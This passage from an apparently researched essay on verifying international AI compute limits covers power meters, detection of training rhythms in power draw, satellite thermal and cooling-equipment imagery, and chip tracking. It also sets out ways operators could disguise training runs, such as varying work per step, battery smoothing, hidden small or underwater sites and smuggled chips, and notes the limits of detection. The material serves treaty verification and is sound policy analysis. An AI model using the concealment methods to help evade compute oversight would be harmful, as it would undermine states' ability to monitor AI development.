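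Parshall's claim holds for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP and above. At 10²⁵ FLOP, using Rubins instead of H100s raises the number of inspections from just below OSHA's annual total to well above it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, random inspection was already impractical with H100s because the whole run fits into one or two buildings.

A government may be able to inspect more sites than OSHA does. Parshall also reports that the Spanish utility Endesa made about 428,000 inspections for electricity fraud in 2024 and found 71,000 cases. Checking a meter takes less time and skill than searching a factory for servers, but Endesa's figures suggest a determined government could make tens of thousands of visits a year.

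Chip efficiency matters less when a cluster has its own meter. Four Rubins would still use as much electricity as 12 homes and run day and night. Even a single Rubin, at about 4 kilowatts, would use close to the amount of power at which Sacramento's utility reported households to the police, although many more businesses than households use that much.

All of these results assume that inspectors can trust the meters and the utilities that run them. That assumption is reasonable when a government is looking for a private violator on its own territory, but not when the government itself is the violator, since it could alter or withhold the records. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own electricity off the grid. In both cases, other countries would have to rely on evidence they can collect themselves, such as satellite images.

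### The rhythm of training

A meter that takes readings several times a second can show what a large load is doing as well as how large it is. Training makes a site's power draw rise and fall regularly, usually about once a second, whereas answering users' requests makes it fluctuate irregularly.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues developed a way to find this beat at a site's main meter. The task is harder than it sounds because the beat drifts. Every step of a training run waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating chip or a congested network link changes the tempo of the whole run. The researchers borrowed a technique from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves:

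1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. In each piece, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. Find the path from piece to piece that follows the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every change of frequency.
4. Report training if the path's average score passes a threshold that only 1% of sites without a large training run would pass.

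A training run's tempo changes slowly, so a single path can follow it. Fluctuations from users' requests change abruptly, and any path that followed them would incur too many penalties.

When the operator made no attempt to hide, the method found at least 96% of training runs, however much the tempo drifted. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency found 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Utilities' smart meters usually store one reading every 15 minutes or longer, so inspectors would need to install their own meters.

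All of these results come from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from earlier work based on published measurements, but they built the model of user requests themselves and have not checked it against real sites. Nobody has yet tested the method on a data centre.

They also simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The method caught at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 settings. Only large variations in the amount of work per step helped the operator much. The most effective version hid up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the method still caught 87% of runs, with false alarms at about 0.1% of sites. In a small experiment with this disguise, the model also needed 93% more computation to learn as much, which would nearly double the run's electricity use. The researchers don't know whether the increase would be as large for a frontier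 model.

Better chip efficiency weakens this evidence less than it weakens a search for large loads, because the signal doesn't depend on size alone. A run on Rubins would draw much less power than the same run on H100s and have smaller swings, but the pattern would be just as clear at the meter of a site that did little else. In the simulations, the method found every run even when training made up only a fifth of the site's load.

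Newer chips may also make training harder to detect from its power draw. Sudden swings in power can disturb the grid, so chips of the GB200's generation have a built-in feature that smooths them. According to Parshall, the remaining swing would be 10% to 20% of rated power or more, depending on the settings and the job, and no one has measured whether a detector would still find it. Batteries or other storage between the chips and the meter could flatten the load further, but inspectors could respond by placing a meter between the chips and the storage.

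Cluster size also affects detection further up the grid. Parshall added the recorded power of real training jobs to recordings from two campus networks. When a 16-chip cluster drew from one phase, he could usually detect its rhythm at the building's main meter and even on a supply of about 5.5 megawatts. When it drew evenly from all three phases, background load mostly hid the rhythm. The jobs took 10 to 16 seconds per step, much slower than the frequencies that Kimpson and colleagues search. They used only 8 or 16 chips, so large runs may well be faster, but a detector for small clusters would need to cover slower rhythms.

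False alarms rule out a nationwide search of this kind for now. Parshall set his detector to give about one false alarm a day on each line, which would mean about six million a month across the country's feeders. Other machinery can also draw power in a regular cycle, as can a data centre that processes requests in large batches. The method is better suited to checking a declared data centre, or a building that inspectors already suspect.

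### What happened with uranium

Intelligence analysts once used electricity consumption to estimate how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union was making for bombs. Enriching uranium means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. In the 1950s the Soviets did this by gaseous diffusion, which takes enormous amounts of power, and a plant's output was proportional to the power it used.

Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how the CIA's Charles Reeves estimated the electricity supply to a plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk in the Urals. Reeves started with a censored magazine photograph of a grid control room and filled in missing details from more than a hundred Soviet publications, travellers' reports and aerial photographs. In April 1959 he estimated the supply at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%. Images from a U-2 spy plane later showed that his estimate was about 10% too high.

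By then, power use was already becoming a less reliable guide to output. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* reports that the Soviet Union opened a pilot centrifuge enrichment plant at the same site in 1957 and had a full industrial plant running there by 1964. In an estimate that year, US intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely. *Soviet centrifuge enrichment* quotes a Soviet export official who said in 1989 that centrifuges used 20 to 30 times less energy than diffusion. At that ratio, centrifuges would have needed 33 to 50 megawatts to match the output from Reeves's 1,000. The signal faded over decades, because the Soviet Union began switching to centrifuges in 1964 and finished only in the early 1990s, according to Podvig's *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (2011).

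Computing closely resembles uranium enrichment in two respects. First, the central estimates of delivered energy per operation fall about 17-fold from A100s in BF16 to Rubins in FP8, nearly as large a drop as in the switch from diffusion to centrifuges. Second, Kimpson and colleagues found that a power reading alone gives an inspector only a loose limit on the hidden computation at a declared site, because the inspector doesn't know how efficiently the operator uses the electricity. US analysts had the same problem in 1965, when they knew roughly how much power the diffusion plants received but not how much uranium the plants enriched with it.

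The main difference is that the Soviet Union concealed its centrifuges for decades, whereas NVIDIA publishes the speed of its chips, so inspectors can revise their assumptions with each generation. They would lose that advantage against a state that designed efficient chips in secret. The American analysts also already knew where the enrichment plants were and misjudged only what was happening inside them, so their experience is a better guide to monitoring declared data centres than to finding hidden ones.

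## What heat and cooling equipment reveal

A site must shed nearly all the electricity it draws as heat, so states that cannot trust another country's meters can look for that heat from orbit. More efficient chips reduce both the power draw and the heat. The 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP gives off about 40 megawatts of heat on H100s in BF16 and about 4 megawatts on Rubins in FP8.

Thermal infrared sensors on satellites measure surface temperature, which can indicate whether a site is running. Ordinary satellite cameras photograph the equipment that carries heat out of the building, which indicates how much heat the site could shed at full load. A building can have its cooling installed and still not be running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50-megawatt building at the Vineland Data Center campus that had all its rooftop cooling installed when a drone photographed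 it in March 2026, but a thermal review found that it was not operating.

### Thermal infrared

Most infrared satellites have too coarse a resolution to pick out a single building. Landsat-8, which the US government runs, has a thermal resolution of 100 metres, and clouds often block its view. HotSat-2, a satellite from the British company SatVu, has a much finer resolution of 3.5 metres and began commercial service in June 2026, as reported in SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

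At a resolution of 3.5 metres, infrared images can show individual pieces of equipment. SatVu (2025) published an image of a large bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, in which some chillers and transformers are warm and others are idle. The image probably dates from 2023, because SatVu's first satellite worked only from June to December of that year, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. The image shows that infrared can reveal activity at a large site whose location is already known, but finding an unknown site is harder.

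*The data heat island effect* (2026) seems to suggest that even coarse infrared could detect data centres. Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues used NASA data with a resolution of 500 metres to examine land temperatures from 2004 to 2024 around 8,472 data centres outside dense cities. Temperatures at the sites rose by an average of 2°C when the data centres opened, and the smallest rise was 0.3°C. The researchers found warming of 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometres away. They assumed that waste heat from the computers caused the warming.

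Waste heat probably didn't cause the reported warming. In a blog post, Andy Masley points out that sunlit buildings and paving are 20 to 35°C hotter than grass, so about 25,000 square metres of new roof and car park would raise the average surface temperature of a 500-metre square by 2°C. He calculates that if a 100-megawatt site spread all its heat over the ground within 1.6 kilometres, each square metre would receive 12.5 watts, too little to cause the 1.5°C of warming reported at that distance. Most of the heat rises and blows away, and he estimates that the rest would warm the ground by 0.02 to 0.05°C.

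In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, Judge (2026) agrees that roofs and car parks are enough to explain the warming. Most of the sites drew only 10 to 20 megawatts, and operators install computers gradually, so heat from the computers doesn't fit a sudden jump in temperature. Masley admits that he cannot fully explain the jump either, since builders pave and roof a site before it opens. The opening dates in the database may be unreliable.

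The same reasoning applies to the 40-megawatt and 4-megawatt sites. The Khazna data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, will have 100 megawatts of capacity on 100,000 square metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. That is 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as strong midday sunlight. If both sites had that density, they would give off the same heat per square metre, but the smaller one would cover a tenth of the area.

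| | 40-megawatt site | 4-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the site | 40,000 m² | 4,000 m² |
| Waste heat, averaged over a 500-metre square | 160 W/m² | 16 W/m² |
| Warming of the square by waste heat, at most | 0.3 to 0.6°C | 0.03 to 0.06°C |
| Warming of the square by sunlit roofs and paving | 3.2°C | 0.3°C |
| Number of 3.5-metre pixels on the site | 3,300 | 330 |

The waste-heat row uses Masley's estimates that 2% to 5% of the heat reaches the ground nearby and that the ground loses about 12.5 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. The row below it assumes that roofs and paving are 20°C hotter than grass. In both cases, sunlight on the building warms the square at least five times as much as the computers do, and a warehouse of that size would look the same. Coarse daytime infrared can therefore reveal new construction but little about what happens inside the building.

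HotSat-2 solves part of this problem. It can distinguish a row of chillers from the surrounding roof and take images at night, when the sun no longer heats the neighbouring buildings. A 4-megawatt site would still cover hundreds of its pixels. An inspector who already suspected a building could check whether its cooling ran at the same level on winter nights as on summer afternoons, which would be unusual for an office. Hospitals and cold stores also run their cooling at night, so a warm chiller alone is weak evidence. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images, including infrared ones, most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

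Heat is even harder to see if it goes into water. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered a site on the seabed, 35 metres down, where 100,000 H100s release 150 to 200 megawatts of heat. In most coastal waters, currents would dilute the heat so much that the surface would warm by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. The surface would warm noticeably, by about 0.7 to 2.4°C, only in calm water. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 kilometres from a Korean nuclear plant, but that plant has a capacity of 5,900 megawatts and releases its heat at the surface.

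HotSat-2 would not help much at sea. It does not record the two longer infrared wavelengths that analysts need to correct for moisture in the air and measure the water's absolute temperature. Teague and colleagues still think an underwater site is an unlikely choice, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs and because satellites could spot the ships and shipyards used to build it. They consider a data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building much easier to set up.

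### Counting fans and cooling towers

Ordinary satellite photographs have been more useful than infrared for measuring data centres. Analysts look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They then estimate the site's power from the cooling units:

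power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans, based on the specifications of hundreds of products. It then accounts for the overhead of heat from power supplies and lighting. To get the power of the whole site, it multiplies the result by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and usually by 1.4 for others.

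Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, at one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Such close agreement is not typical. Product specifications suggest that the real capacity could be half or twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which has a published capacity of 300 megawatts, the Federation of American Scientists cites Epoch AI estimates ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts.

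Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some sites also have little visible equipment to count. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

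The method works best when analysts know roughly where to look, often from news reports, permits or company statements. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite imagery poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, partly because recent images are harder to get than old ones and a finished site changes little. Sites under construction are easier to follow. Analysts need a resolution of about 50 centimetres to recognise the main features, and better than 30 centimetres to make out the small fans on an air-cooled chiller.

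Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It warns that many sites below 100 megawatts are missing. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and relies mostly on public sources, so these gaps do not measure what an intelligence agency could find. However, most of the sites it missed are probably not trying to hide.

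### The 10-megawatt level

The usual estimate is that satellites can reliably find data centres of 10 megawatts or more. It comes from a program for recognising data centres that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

Four sites are too few to establish a firm boundary, and none was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might find most 5-megawatt sites or none. The 4-megawatt Rubin site falls in this untested range. The success of a nationwide search would also depend on how often the program mistook ordinary buildings for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and that more effort or an intelligence agency's better tools might reveal smaller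 sites.

They also give a physical reason to expect detection to get harder at around this size, which is that smaller sites use more ordinary cooling equipment:

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Approximate load | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
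| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Cooling towers of the first kind make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a cooling tower stands out on a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. At the bottom level, the whole data centre fits into a 12-metre container. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but these also show only the outside of the building, and a state can refuse the aircraft and drones access to its airspace.

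All these levels assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if an operator is trying to, inspectors cannot fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They stress that researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment. Finding nothing suspicious in satellite images is therefore much weaker evidence than finding a suspicious site.

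### How much computing fits below 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 megawatts. That is slightly low even for actual H100s, since most estimates put the power needed for 10,000 of them at 13 to 16 megawatts. The equivalence no longer holds for newer chips because computing capacity per megawatt has risen with every generation. The size of the cooling equipment depends on megawatts, so equipment of the same size can serve more computing capacity when the chips are newer.

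The next table shows how many H100s would match the peak speed of a 10-megawatt site. The figures are based on assumed site power of 1,280 to 1,850 watts per H100, 1,810 per GB200 and 2,500 to 3,500 per Rubin.

| Format | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5,400 to 7,800 | 14,000 | 12,000 to 16,000 |
| 8-bit | 5,400 to 7,800 | 14,000 | 25,000 to 35,000 |
| 4-bit | not supported | 28,000 | 51,000 to 71,000 |

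The first row uses the standard definition of an H100-equivalent. The second compares all chips at 8 bits, as Epoch AI does because it believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. The third compares the newer chips' 4-bit rate with the H100's 8-bit rate, its fastest for training. Chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak rate in shorter formats, so the real gain at 4 bits is smaller than the table shows.

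A Rubin site has little or no more capacity for 16-bit arithmetic than a GB200 site. For 8-bit arithmetic, a Rubin site just under the 10-megawatt level has three to seven times the capacity of an H100 site with the same cooling equipment.

Each of Koopmanschap and Barten's levels therefore moves towards the one below it. At 8 bits, about 1,130 Rubins provide 10,000 H100-equivalents and draw 2.8 to 4 megawatts. An ordinary air-cooled chiller, of the kind found on hospitals, removes about one megawatt of heat, so the site would need three or four. For 1,000 H100-equivalents, the load would be 280 to 400 kilowatts.

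A 3.2-megawatt site, the biggest that Clymer's program missed, would need about three and a half years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP using H100s in BF16. Using Rubins in FP8 at 40% utilisation, it would need about 130 days.

Newer chips make visible cooling equipment a stronger clue. They pack more power into each rack, so the same equipment may stand beside a smaller building, and designs without visible cooling become harder to build. But Rubin accepts warm coolant, so an operator can often replace chillers and cooling towers with simple outdoor radiators and fans. Clymer's program and Epoch AI's model would need testing on such sites to show how well they work there.

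### Tracking the chips instead

Scher and Thiergart conclude from problems like these that verification should rely mainly on tracking chips rather than on finding data centres. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, then use security cameras or, later, devices on the chip that report its location to make sure it stayed there. They could count chips this way however little electricity the chips used.

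They also argue that inspecting every large data centre would waste effort, since most have nothing to do with AI, and would intrude on sensitive sites such as those that run classified government networks. In 2024, more than 80% of the industry's electricity went to work other than AI. Their other reason is that the chip supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories able to make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies produce the fast memory these chips need, and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data-centre construction as a second line of evidence.

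Better chips make tracking harder in one way, because the same training run needs fewer of them. The 22,000 H100s needed for the 100-day run are about one in 900 of the world's frontier AI chips, and the 1,650 Rubins that could replace them are about one in 12,000. A registry that could safely lose track of one H100 in a thousand would have to be more than ten times as accurate for Rubins.

Chips that companies have already sold are a harder problem, because tracking from the factory cannot locate them and many have gone missing from official records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's total. The median is 30 times what the H100 run would need. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding such hidden capacity is the part of an agreement most likely to fail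 as the computing limit gets lower.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* replies that the parties would locate and begin tracking a very large share of existing chips on the day an agreement began, leaving few for a violator to hide. It also relies on whistleblowers, whom the agreement would protect and reward. The initial count depends on governments cooperating. A government that planned to cheat could under-report its stock, and other countries would then need satellites, informants or sales records to find the missing chips.

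Satellite evidence and chip tracking therefore depend on each other. If the parties could keep new chips out of hidden sites, a violator would have only the chips it had hidden before the agreement began. If those were mostly H100s, cooling equipment could still reveal a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, though probably not one spread over two years. The later an agreement starts, the more of the unaccounted-for chips will be Rubins and their successors, and the less heat they will give off for the same training.
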